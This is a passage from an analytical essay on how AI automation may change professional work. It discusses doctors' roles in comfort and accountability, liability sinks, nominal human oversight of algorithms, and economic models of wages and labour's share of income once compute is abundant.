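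Imas says that the whole argument depends on whether clients want a person. Cars replaced horses because travellers only wanted to get somewhere. The relational sector can grow large only if, in enough jobs, the service becomes less valuable when a machine replaces the person. Imas notes that care, education, hospitality and similar sectors already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But these workers spend some of their hours on tasks that machines could take over, so the number is a poor measure of how much of their work clients would pay extra to get from a person.

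In medicine, the patient often isn't the one paying. A patient might value the half hour with a doctor at $200, while an insurer that gets no benefit from the comfort refuses to pay $90 for it. Patients could pay for it themselves, but then only those who could afford a doctor would get one.

### Comfort without exclusivity

The exclusion experiments give little reason to expect growing demand for consolation. Under the formula, a patient who has just heard that she has cancer would value a doctor's company more if someone else wanted it badly and couldn't get it. Some people do take pride in having a famous surgeon, but a grieving family is unlikely to value a kind doctor mainly because other families don't have one.

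A doctor's attention is scarce in another sense, because half an hour spent with one patient can't be spent with another. This scarcity makes it expensive but doesn't explain why anyone would want it. If people want comfort from a human being, they must value something about the encounter itself. Experiments on empathy from AI can test this more directly than art auctions can.

The sociologist Allison Pugh suggests what that might be in *The Last Human Job* (2024). She interviewed and observed people whose work depends on relationships, including doctors, therapists, teachers, chaplains and hairdressers. She calls their shared work "connective labor", which means understanding another person emotionally and showing them that understanding. It differs from the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's older idea of emotional labour, in which workers manage their own feelings to produce the right impression.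 Connective labour depends on the client too, who has to recognise herself in what the practitioner reflects back.

Suppose the cancer patient says in a flat voice that she's fine. The doctor notices the tone, feels uneasy and asks whether she's worried about telling her children. She says no, they're grown up, but her husband died on this ward. The doctor guessed wrong, but the guess gave the patient something to correct, and now they can talk about what frightens her. According to Pugh, being seen like this gives people dignity, builds trust and helps the rest of the work succeed. For example, a patient who feels understood may be more willing to accept an unpleasant treatment.

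Pugh found that employers were already making this work harder before AI could do much of it. They shorten appointments, set targets and require staff to follow scripts and record what they do, so a doctor may spend much of a conversation typing. Standard procedures can help, as when a checklist reminds a tired doctor to mention a side effect, but they also take time and attention away from the client. And once a conversation follows a script, replacing the person who reads it seems like less of a loss.

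This is awkward for Imas, because it suggests that employers may cut human contact even where clients value it. In the imaging department described earlier, the doctors no longer read scans. Together they spend 60 hours a week checking and signing reports and 60 telling patients bad news. If a script cut each conversation from half an hour to ten minutes, the conversations would take 20 hours a week, and the department would need two doctors instead of three. It would see the saving in its accounts at once, but it might have no record of the harm to patients. Starbucks could see that its customers weren't staying, but a cancer patient can't easily leave for another hospital.

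Pugh's evidence is stronger on how practitioners connect with people than on how much clients would pay for that connection. Many of the people she spoke to had built their careers around these relationships, so they had reason to think them important. They may still be right, but her evidence doesn't fill the gap in the data that Imas describes.

It is also unclear whether spending on comfort would grow faster than income. People whose income doubles don't get twice as many tumours or lose twice as many relatives. Demand would have to grow through longer conversations and more attention, and Imas lists "a more attentive doctor" among the things richer people always want. An hour with a doctor may well be better than half an hour, but ten hours probably wouldn't be better than one.

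Patients who strongly want a human being might not need that person to be a doctor. A nurse or a chaplain may be better at sitting with a frightened patient, and usually costs less. The doctor has an advantage when comfort depends on knowledge or responsibility, as when a patient asks whether someone should have caught the tumour sooner. In Garicano's terms, reading the scan and comforting the patient then form a strong bundle. But if a machine can answer the patient's medical questions while a nurse sits beside her, the hospital doesn't need a doctor to give her the human company she wants.

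## The case that the human role becomes nominal

A hospital can have a doctor sign every scan report but give them almost no say in the conclusions. Sceptics expect automation to lead to this kind of nominal oversight, in which the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome. In their account, the person who signs mostly takes the blame, unlike Garicano's manager, who settles disputes, or Imas's doctor, who comforts patients.

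### Two accidents

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator. Designers, managers and regulators all help determine what an automated system does, but after an accident attention turns to whoever was at the controls.

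Early on 28 March 1979, workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left another valve shut after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed its position.

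The operators could not measure the cooling water directly, so they had to infer its level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. Thinking there was too much water, they turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish agrees that the operators made things worse, but objects that this account leaves out everyone outside the control room. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble but kept the reactor running, and the designers had built a control room that hid the fault.

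The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more information to work with. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors on their Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed over control. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, which slowed the plane until it stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and Elish accepts that the crew should have had enough knowledge and time to do so. But the nose rose so steeply that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. All 228 people on board died.

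American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had started replacing the sensors. Elish traces the blame partly to aviation rules. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under these rules, only the pilot can be blamed if the handover itself goes wrong. Yet two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses, so they had little practice for an emergency.

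Two accidents are too few to show how often this happens, and Elish offers a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the New York Times blamed a computer mistake. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had found the software error. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, and where operators could see that something was wrong.

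A missed tumour falls somewhere in between. It usually emerges slowly, which leaves time for a proper investigation. But unlike the Therac-25 technician, the doctor had the evidence on a screen, and anyone can look at the scan again years later and ask how she missed it.

### Liability sinks in medicine

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, apply her argument to medical law in England. They fear that doctors will absorb liability the way a heat sink draws unwanted heat out of a machine. In their example, an AI system recommends that a patient with diabetes start insulin, and the doctor can accept or override the advice. The doctor may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Guidance from England's National Health Service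 still leaves the final decision to her and warns that she may be legally accountable for it.

A doctor's hospital would normally pay any damages. But to make the hospital vicariously liable, the patient must first establish that the doctor was at fault, so the doctor can lose her reputation even if she pays nothing. She is also easier to sue than the software's developer. A product liability claim requires the patient to prove a defect in opaque software, and British law may not even count software sold by itself as a product. Lawton and colleagues add that doctors often blame themselves after an error, even when the organisation was responsible. Learning from the mistake can help them recover, but that is hard if nobody can explain what the software did.

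In a study by Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, diabetes and obstetrics clinicians used mock-ups of AI tools in consultations with actors playing patients. The clinicians widely agreed that they would be liable for any harm. One refused to "put my GMC registration on the line" for a tool's statistics (the General Medical Council licenses British doctors). The clinicians generally preferred a tool that gave them risk figures without recommending a treatment. That makes sense, because a doctor who overrides a recommendation may later have to justify doing so in court. Clinicians elsewhere seem less certain of the law. In an Alan Turing Institute survey, only 30% of respondents clearly understood who was responsible when an AI system contributed to a mistake.

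In June 2026, Medical Protection, a society that supports doctors facing negligence claims, warned in *Closing the AI liability gap* that doctors may look negligent if they reject good advice from a machine, and become the obvious target if they follow bad advice. It gives two hypothetical cases. In one, a GP follows an AI recommendation to increase a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the patient has a serious bleed. In the other, an AI system misses an abnormality on a chest X-ray, a radiologist reassured by the result misses it too, and the patient dies of lung cancer.

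Neither doctor fits the idea of a moral crumple zone well. The GP could have questioned the higher dose, especially as the patient had just had a stomach upset, and the radiologist had the X-ray to look at. Medical Protection says that the developers should share the liability, not that the doctors are blameless. It has an interest in that outcome because it helps doctors deal with claims, and it funded the 2024 paper by Lawton and colleagues. It expects that it may take years to learn how many such claims will arise. The liability sink is a plausible reading of English law, but it doesn't yet have a series of court cases to support it.

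### How oversight rules can make things worse

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green (2021), who studies technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them, and that by assuming they can, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use.

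Suppose a machine misses 20 tumours in every 1,000. A hospital board would reject it if it worked alone, but approves it because a doctor will sign every report. If the doctors have a minute and a half to check each draft and catch one in ten of the machine's misses, the hospital still misses 18 tumours in every 1,000. The board has accepted almost the same risk it would have refused without the doctors' signatures.

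Green argues that such policies also let vendors and agencies shift accountability to frontline staff. One of his examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a mistaken facial recognition match. The police officers who relied on the match had a duty to check it, but so did the people who decided to use the software that way.

The harm done by the false reassurance depends on what would have happened without it. If the board would have bought the machine anyway, the doctors' checks at least save two patients in every 1,000. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using it is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then win approval through a democratic public review. Under a similar rule, the hospital would have to test how many errors its doctors catch in a minute and a half before it could rely on them as a safeguard.

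### Paid to take the blame

Kingsbury's idea of "meat shields" applies this argument to the labour market. If someone has to take the blame, a company may find it convenient to hire that person, or even more convenient to use a subcontractor. *The Future of Everything Is Lies, I Guess* gives the example of a summer supplement in the Chicago Sun-Times that contained nonsense written by a language model. The newspaper had got the supplement from King Features, which had subcontracted all 64 pages to a freelancer, Marco Buscaglia. Buscaglia apologised, and so did Melissa Bell, the chief executive of the newspaper's parent company. Kingsbury asks why the editors and managers in the chain between them did not apologise.

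Buscaglia had more control than Elish's operators because he chose to use the language model and could have checked what it wrote. Bell's apology also shows that blame can reach people at the top of an organisation. Kingsbury doesn't estimate how many meat shields there will be and describes the series of essays as "neither balanced nor complete".

Long before AI, companies paid straw directors and others to take the blame. In a 1984 book on the pharmaceutical industry, the criminologist John Braithwaite reported interviewing two American executives with the title "vice-president responsible for going to jail". Joel Lexchin, who recounts this in his own work on the industry, explains that if a court convicted their company and imposed a prison sentence, they would serve it.

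A reviewer for the law site Jotwell suggests that the role of taking the blame may have passed from companies' chief lawyers to their chief compliance officers, who are supposed to make sure staff obey the law. The American bank Washington Mutual went through nine chief compliance officers in seven years. The reviewer thinks the tenth was willing to confront the board because he felt no loyalty to it. A company that hires someone to take the blame may therefore get someone with good reason to expose its problems.

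In *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, Braithwaite (2022) argues that everyone responsible for a corporate crime should have to answer for it, including the company, its executives, its auditors and other firms that helped, though mostly without criminal punishment. A company would then gain little from employing a vice-president to take the blame and go to jail, because the others would still have to answer for what they did.

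### When nobody can be blamed

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies describes a different way to avoid responsibility, which he calls an accountability sink. A rule or procedure determines the decision, so nobody can be blamed for it. The essay *Accountability Sinks* similarly describes bureaucratic process as "an accountability management technique" rather than a way to work efficiently.

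Suppose a hospital committee decides not to follow up any scan that the machine scores below 0.20, and a patient with a score of 0.19 turns out to have a tumour. The receptionist who takes her complaint can't change the rule, the doctor followed it, and the committee never saw her scan. Her complaint never reaches anyone who both made the decision and has to justify it to her.

Accountability sinks, such as procedures that an institution can blame instead of a person, are a problem for the prediction that professionals will keep their jobs by taking responsibility. If a hospital can blame a procedure, it doesn't need to pay a doctor to take the blame. Hiring someone for that purpose is worthwhile only if something stops the hospital from blaming the procedure, such as a law that requires a doctor's signature or a public that insists on holding a named person responsible.

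A hospital could also use both methods, answering patients' private complaints by citing the procedure and newspaper reports of a death by naming the doctor who signed. Either way, the committee that chose the threshold has little reason to reconsider it.

### When blame is fair

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that it is fair to blame people only if they knew what they were doing and had control over it. But ignorance is no excuse for someone who should have known better, such as a doctor who never asks how often the machine is wrong. Similarly, we can blame a drunk driver for getting into the car even if he was unable to steer.

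| Who | What they could know | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Operators at Three Mile Island | Their instruments misled them about the cooling water | Leave the emergency pumps running |
| Pilots of Flight 447 | How to recover from a stall, though the warnings were confusing | Lower the nose, if they coordinated |
| Radiologist in Medical Protection's example | What the X-ray showed | Report the abnormality |
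| Doctor with a minute and a half per draft | Little beyond the machine's conclusion | Refuse to sign, at some cost |

Of the people in the table, the radiologist seems the fairest target for blame, and the operators at Three Mile Island the least fair. The operators controlled the pumps but lacked the information they needed to use them properly. Flight 447 is harder to judge, because the pilots had the means to correct their mistake, but their training and the cockpit's design both contributed to it.

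Under the "responsible corporate officer" or Park doctrine, American courts can convict executives of certain offences that they neither took part in nor knew about. Ropes & Gray's *CEO Sentenced to Six Months in Prison After Park Doctrine Plea* (2020) warns that such convictions can lead to jail. But the law professor Sam Buell, in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sam Buell on the Responsibility Gap in Corporate Crime*, says that executives have a defence if they were powerless to prevent the violation. That defence should protect a worker who is kept on only to take the blame for a machine and has no authority over it, but it might not protect the executive who chose the machine.

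Legal scholars disagree about whether this is a good model. Sepinwall (2014), in *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility*, defends punishing executives who lacked "consciousness of wrongdoing" but had a responsible share in what their company did. Hasnas (2019), in *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus*, argues that extending the doctrine would probably increase corporate crime and make it harder to build law-abiding company cultures.

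### The signatory who agreed to it

A defender of the arrangement could reply that the doctor takes the job freely and knowingly, is paid for the risk and can refuse to sign. People often make similar agreements. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan, for example, must repay the bank if the friend can't, even though the guarantor did nothing wrong. The doctor's pay may also be a reason in itself to hold her responsible. Sepinwall (2021) discusses theories on which people share responsibility for a group's wrongdoing because they benefit from it.

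This reply justifies holding the doctor liable much better than it justifies blaming her. The guarantor owes the money but isn't at fault for the friend's default, and paying him a fee wouldn't change that. Similarly, a hospital can pay a doctor to bear the cost of the machine's errors, but it can't make her morally at fault for an error she had no chance of catching. The patient also never agreed to the arrangement, and he may have taken the signature to mean that a doctor had read his scan.

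Even as a defence of liability, the reply works only if the doctor knows what she is accepting. In the imaging department described earlier, each doctor spends 20 hours a week checking 800 drafts, or about 40,000 a year. Suppose a successful claim costs $500,000, and the hospital offers her an extra $50,000 a year to cover the claims herself. If one draft in a million leads to a claim, she should expect to pay an average of $20,000 a year, so the offer may be attractive. If the rate is one in 10,000, the average rises to $2,000,000 a year, and she would be foolish to accept. She can't tell whether the offer is a good one without good data on the machine's errors.

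She also needs to be able to refuse in practice. Suppose she has doubts about one draft in ten and reads those 80 scans in full, at six minutes each. That takes eight of her 20 hours and leaves time to check only 480 of the other 720 drafts, so 240 go unchecked every week. She can use her right to refuse if the hospital accepts the delay or brings in another doctor. But if it replaces her with someone who signs faster, she can only refuse by giving up her job, which a senior consultant might be able to afford but a trainee with debts probably couldn't.

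Lawton, Porter and Habli similarly think that doctors should remain liable but that developers should share the liability. They think doctors can take meaningful responsibility only if they have the right information and understanding. If a doctor has that information and can hold back a report without being punished, she has a weak complaint when she is blamed for signing without looking.

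## The case that both roles will shrink

The sceptics think doctors will still have a job, even if it consists of taking the blame. The last of the four views is that even this role will shrink, along with the work of comforting patients. Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who also helped develop the task model, gives the economic version of this view in *We Won't be Missed*. He expects people to keep working, but for a share of income that shrinks towards zero, even when their work is comforting others.

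### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo assumes that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, or compute. He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit. Even then, some jobs may not be worth automating, because a machine that can do them may cost more than a person.

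He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless the amount or value of that work keeps growing too. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and making decisions. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely while the amount of that work stays the same and its value stays within bounds. His examples include the arts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work, and he suspects that academic economists belong there too. He doesn't classify consolation, but he thinks socially intensive work such as hospitality may be supplementary.

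In the model, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. If only people did a bottleneck task, its output would stay the same while everything else grew, so moving some compute to that task would raise total output. People may keep some supplementary work because the compute is more useful elsewhere.

The headline of Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents as a firm prediction what the paper only raises as a possibility. If every kind of work turns out to be a bottleneck, machines will do some of each kind.

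### A ceiling on wages

The model measures any kind of work in the same way:

work done = hours worked by people + compute used ÷ compute needed per hour of work

If it takes 20 units of compute to reproduce an hour of counselling, 100 units provide five hours of it, and the model treats them as identical to five hours with a counsellor. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, total output takes a similar form:

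output = A × (compute + compute equivalent of workers) + N

A is what one more unit of compute adds to output. The compute equivalent is the compute it would take to replace the workers who compete with machines, and N is what the remaining workers contribute. Before AGI, production needs both machines and people, so more machines can make each worker more valuable. After AGI, their contributions are added together, so building another data centre does not raise a counsellor's pay.

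Nobody will pay a counsellor more than the cost of the compute that would do the same job. Her wage equals that cost if machines also provide counselling, and must be lower if only people do, since otherwise automating her work would save money.

Someone who can do several tasks will move to the one that would take the most compute to reproduce. If comforting patients would take more compute than reading scans, doctors will end up comforting patients, as predicted, but the cost of that compute will still cap their pay.

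A real price for compute gives a rough idea of how this works. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the mid-October rental price of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The two earlier prices in the table come from The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* and are for one-year contracts, so they aren't strictly comparable. The amounts of compute and the last price are invented.

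| Price of one chip for an hour | Wage ceiling if an hour of counselling takes 20 chip-hours | Wage ceiling if it takes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (October 2025) | $34.00 | $3.40 |
| $2.35 (March 2026) | $47.00 | $4.70 |
| $2.74 (October 2026) | $54.80 | $5.48 |
| $0.50 (invented) | $10.00 | $1.00 |

If the machine needs 20 chip-hours for an hour of counselling, a counsellor who charges $40 an hour costs more than the machine at the October 2025 price and less at the March 2026 price. But if better software cuts the requirement to two chip-hours, she costs more at every price in the table.

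The ceiling can therefore rise for a while. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise in chip prices to soaring demand for AI models. GeekWire reports a similar argument from economists at Citadel Securities, who think a rush to automate would raise the price of compute and so slow the replacement of workers.

In the long run, Restrepo expects the price of compute, measured in goods, to settle at A, and the wage ceiling to settle with it. Wages then stop growing with the economy, though they needn't fall to zero. If it would take 100 units of compute to replace everyone who works, labour gets at most half of all income when machines supply another 100 units, at most 10% when they supply 900, and at most 1% when they supply 9,900. The counsellor may earn the same wage throughout.

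Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AGI. If they did, some of them could raise total output by setting up a zone without AGI and producing what they used to, and a competitive economy would already have made that gain. The argument holds only if people and compute are the only scarce resources. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss how it could fail. For example, machines may already have used the wood that people would need if they wanted to return to the forest and make things by hand.

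### Why singers didn't take over the economy

Unlike the wage ceiling, the argument in Trammell's Forethought essay doesn't depend on machines being able to reproduce the service. He accepts that for some services, such as a concert, the human performer is part of what people are buying, but he doubts that they will spend much of their income on such services.

He begins with a case where they would. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods each person has and L the amount of human services:

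satisfaction = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

Human services can come to dominate the economy even if people have only a mild taste for human company. Suppose machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. People tire of having more of the same goods, so each extra unit is soon worth very little. If the quantity of human services (L) stays at 1 and prices reflect what the last unit is worth to the buyer, human services take 9% of spending when the quantity of machine-made goods (K) is 1 and 99% when K is 10.

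The result changes if growth brings new kinds of goods, each as satisfying as the first:

| Machine-made goods per person | Kinds of machine-made goods | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 2 | 35% |
| 10 | 10 | 1% |

Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of what people spend, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of GDP.

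Even a unique product can lose market share to new ones. Only one company makes Coca-Cola, and it can limit supply to the most profitable level. Yet the original drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%, because other companies kept inventing new sodas.

Trammell also points out that human services take time to enjoy. As machine-made entertainment improves, spending an evening at a concert means giving up something better. This seems less relevant to consolation, since a patient who has just learned she has cancer isn't weighing time with her doctor against a film. But she may have to choose between seeing a doctor on Tuesday and talking to a machine now.

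Singers may be the wrong comparison, because Imas has in mind nurses, teachers and therapists, who together earn far more than performers do. Trammell treats nursing and teaching as exceptions to his pattern, but he thinks they have kept their share because no machine could do the work. Imas thinks that people also want a person to do it. We can't settle this from history, because until recently nobody could buy nursing that wasn't done by a person.

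Trammell's argument depends on inventors continuing to find machine-made goods that people want as much as the old ones. Imas told Patel that labour's share of income could go to zero if the variety of such goods grew fast enough and the variety of human services didn't. But new human services appear too, such as psychotherapy and physiotherapy, which medieval Mongolia didn't have.

### If laws and tastes change

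The wage ceiling doesn't apply where the law requires a doctor's signature, because no amount of compute can legally replace a licensed doctor. Restrepo's model doesn't include such laws. Trammell told Patel that licensing, and the custom of having human judges and jurors, struck him as "transitional". He expects more efficient political systems run by AI to outcompete the alternatives.

In the imaging department, the hospital or its insurer could take on liability for every scan, and the law could stop requiring a signature. Patients might get used to hearing bad news from a machine that can take as long as they need. These are predictions about institutions and tastes, and neither follows from the economics. For them to come true, insurers would have to be able to price the machine's errors, lawmakers would have to drop the signature requirement, and patients would have to feel comforted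 by the machine.

Either change could happen without the other. If liability moves to firms but patients still want to talk to a person, doctors will keep that role and stop signing reports. They will sign reports and rarely meet patients if the law stays the same but patients accept comfort from machines. Both roles will shrink only if both changes happen or if, as Trammell expects, people find other things to spend their money on.

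Competition may also be slower to remove legal protections than Trammell suggests. A licensing law applies to every hospital in the country, so a hospital without doctors can't open and undercut the others. The pressure would have to come from abroad, or from voters who see that other countries have cheaper care.

### When the person is part of the service

Restrepo considers the objection that a therapist's human touch may be impossible to reproduce. He asks readers whether they would still insist on a human if an AI system performed as well as the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. He also asks whether they would keep sick children away from a superhuman medical system because it lacked "the human touch". He concludes that enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks, so an hour of therapy may need a large but finite amount.

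The sick child is a poor test of this, because her parents mainly want her to get better. If she dies, they may want the doctor who treated her to sit with them. A machine would not be that doctor, even if more compute helped it find better words.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply to Restrepo with the example of athletes. Part of what fans pay for is watching a human struggle and succeed, so it is hard to say what the compute equivalent would be. Fradkin remarks in his conversation with Benzell that a machine could do jobs where people demand a person only by tricking them.

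Benzell's example is a Jewish ceremony in which parents redeem a firstborn son by paying five silver coins to a kohen, a member of the priestly family. Fradkin could imagine a virtual kohen, but Benzell said a human rabbi would decide whether paying the robot counted. Similarly, a doctor's signature has legal effect because people have agreed that it does.

Even without a ceiling, wages can fall behind the rest of the economy. Thompson and colleagues point out that machines don't need to do every kind of work for the economy to grow without limit, only enough of it. If human comfort is supplementary in Restrepo's sense, its value stays bounded while everything else grows, so its share of income approaches zero even though no machine can provide it. Comfort from a person keeps its share only if it is impossible to reproduce and people's spending on it rises roughly in line with their incomes.

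Thompson and colleagues give some reason to think they might. Restrepo's production function covers people's tastes as well as technology, and it assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output. Under that assumption, people who become twice as rich buy twice as much of everything. But Lashkari's own study with Comin and Mestieri, which Imas relies on, found that people spend differently as they get richer. This weakens Restrepo's assumption, but it doesn't show that people will spend the extra money on comfort.

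### The limit and the next twenty years

Restrepo's results describe what happens as compute grows towards infinity, but the model includes no date. Benzell, an economist who expects labour's share to fall a long way, still guessed on a podcast that there is less than a 10% chance of it dropping below 1% within a century of AGI.

Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ calculations a second and a single human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. (Lichtenberg gives 10¹⁸ as the total for all human brains, which would mean that computers overtook us long ago.) A rough calculation from Restrepo's figures gives eight billion brains 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of today's computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, machines would catch up in 16 to 23 years, at which point labour could still get up to half of all income. Seven years later, the limit would be about 1%.

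This estimate is very rough. A machine may need far less compute than a brain to do the same work, and the limit on labour's share applies only once machines do all the bottleneck work. Still, it suggests that the next twenty years could look nothing like the long run, which might arrive soon afterwards.

Compute may also grow more slowly. Thompson and colleagues note that the performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. They also cite a 2024 study which estimated that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year. AI has improved a great deal since then, but a task that machines can do may still take years to become worth automating.

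What happens to doctors in the meantime depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, Restrepo expects machines to take over tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least compute, while total wages rise. If the limit is algorithms, each breakthrough can change wages suddenly. Workers whose tasks machines can't yet do may earn a large premium, which disappears once machines can do the last of those tasks. If doctors earn more than ever for talking to patients in the 2030s, that would be consistent with both Imas's prediction and Restrepo's.

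## What happens to professional work when machines take the technical tasks

Computers have been taking over tasks in office jobs for more than forty years. Earlier computers were far less capable than today's, but their effects on jobs and pay provide some evidence for testing the four views. As they lost tasks, some occupations shrank and became better paid, while others grew and became worse paid.

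### Easy tasks and hard tasks

In 1980 accounting clerks and inventory clerks seemed equally exposed to the computer. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, and inventory clerks kept stock records and worked out prices. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, estimated what happened to each in the United States, with pay adjusted for inflation:

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
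|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

They explain the difference in pay between accounting clerks and inventory clerks by which tasks the machines took. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them the discrepancies that need some thought. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and those who did it earned more. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations, which were the hardest part of their job, and kept the counting and stocking. Almost anyone can count boxes, so more people took the job and its pay fell.

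Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations. They rated the expertise a task demands by looking for words in its official description that are rare in ordinary writing and belong to a particular field. They then compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18%, and employment tended to fall.

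They admit that the employment result has another possible explanation. Accounting clerks may have become rarer because fewer people qualified, or because each clerk did more work and firms didn't want more bookkeeping. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since few firms need more bookkeeping than their accounts require.

A radiologist who no longer reads scans is in the same position as the inventory clerk. Reading scans takes years to learn, but glancing over a machine's draft takes less skill, and many people who couldn't read a scan can comfort a patient. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) therefore expect that doctors' pay may fall as AI erodes their monopoly on diagnosis. Nurse practitioners, who have advanced training but often may not make complex diagnoses, could take on more of the work and earn more, though Autor and Thompson add that medical guilds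 "will surely try to block their path".

So even if accountability and consolation are what remains, the framework implies lower pay for professionals unless the law keeps other people out.

Gans reaches a similar result with a different argument in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, where a job's most expert task sets its wage. Suppose reading scans is worth $200 an hour, explaining treatments $120 and sitting with frightened patients $40. A doctor who does all three costs $200 an hour, even while sitting with patients. If a machine takes over reading scans, the doctor's wage falls to $120. If a chaplain takes over sitting with patients instead, the doctor's wage stays at $200, but the hospital no longer pays that rate for the sitting.

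### More time for what is left

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, asks when the remaining job would be better and when it would only be smaller. One reason for hope is that people do a task better when they have more time for it. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the arithmetic behind this using a model by Gans and Avi Goldfarb that builds on the O-ring idea.

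In the model, a job's output is the product of the qualities of its tasks. The quality of a task done by hand is the hours spent on it times the worker's productivity. Suppose a doctor with a productivity of 1 divides eight hours equally between four tasks. Each task has a quality of 2, so output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine then does two of the tasks with quality θ each, the doctor can spend four hours on each of the other two, and output becomes θ × θ × 4 × 4, or 16θ². This is more than 16 whenever θ is above 1, so the machine improves the service even if it does its tasks only a little more than half as well as the doctor did.

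With n tasks, k of them automated, h hours and productivity a, output rises if

θᵏ × (ah ÷ (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ > (ah ÷ n)ⁿ

The result depends on the hospital letting the doctor keep all eight hours and on demand growing enough to keep all the doctors busy.

Imas also gives a reason to worry about jobs with few tasks left. Say it costs a firm $10 million to automate a task. If the workers have 19 other tasks, the firm still needs them afterwards. If it is their last task, the firm saves their entire pay. Imas is writing about truck drivers, but a profession reduced to accountability and consolation would have the same problem. Once a hospital had found another way to provide one of them, it would save the workers' entire pay by automating the other. A reader replied that on this model white-collar workers become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

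### Travel agents and accountants

Recent American figures differ widely across several occupations. The job counts and projections in the first three rows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents*, *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, and *Accountants and Auditors*. The pay for accountants comes from O*NET's *National Wages 13-2011.00*. The pay for radiologists comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, and the projection for them comes from CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

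| Occupation | Jobs | Annual pay, 2025 | Projected change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | 61,500 (2025) | $50,160 (median) | None, 2025–35 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 (2025) | $50,670 (median) | −6%, 2025–35 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,579,800 (2024) | $83,680 (median) | +5%, 2024–34 |
| Radiologists | Not given | $571,000 (average) | +5%, 2024–34 |

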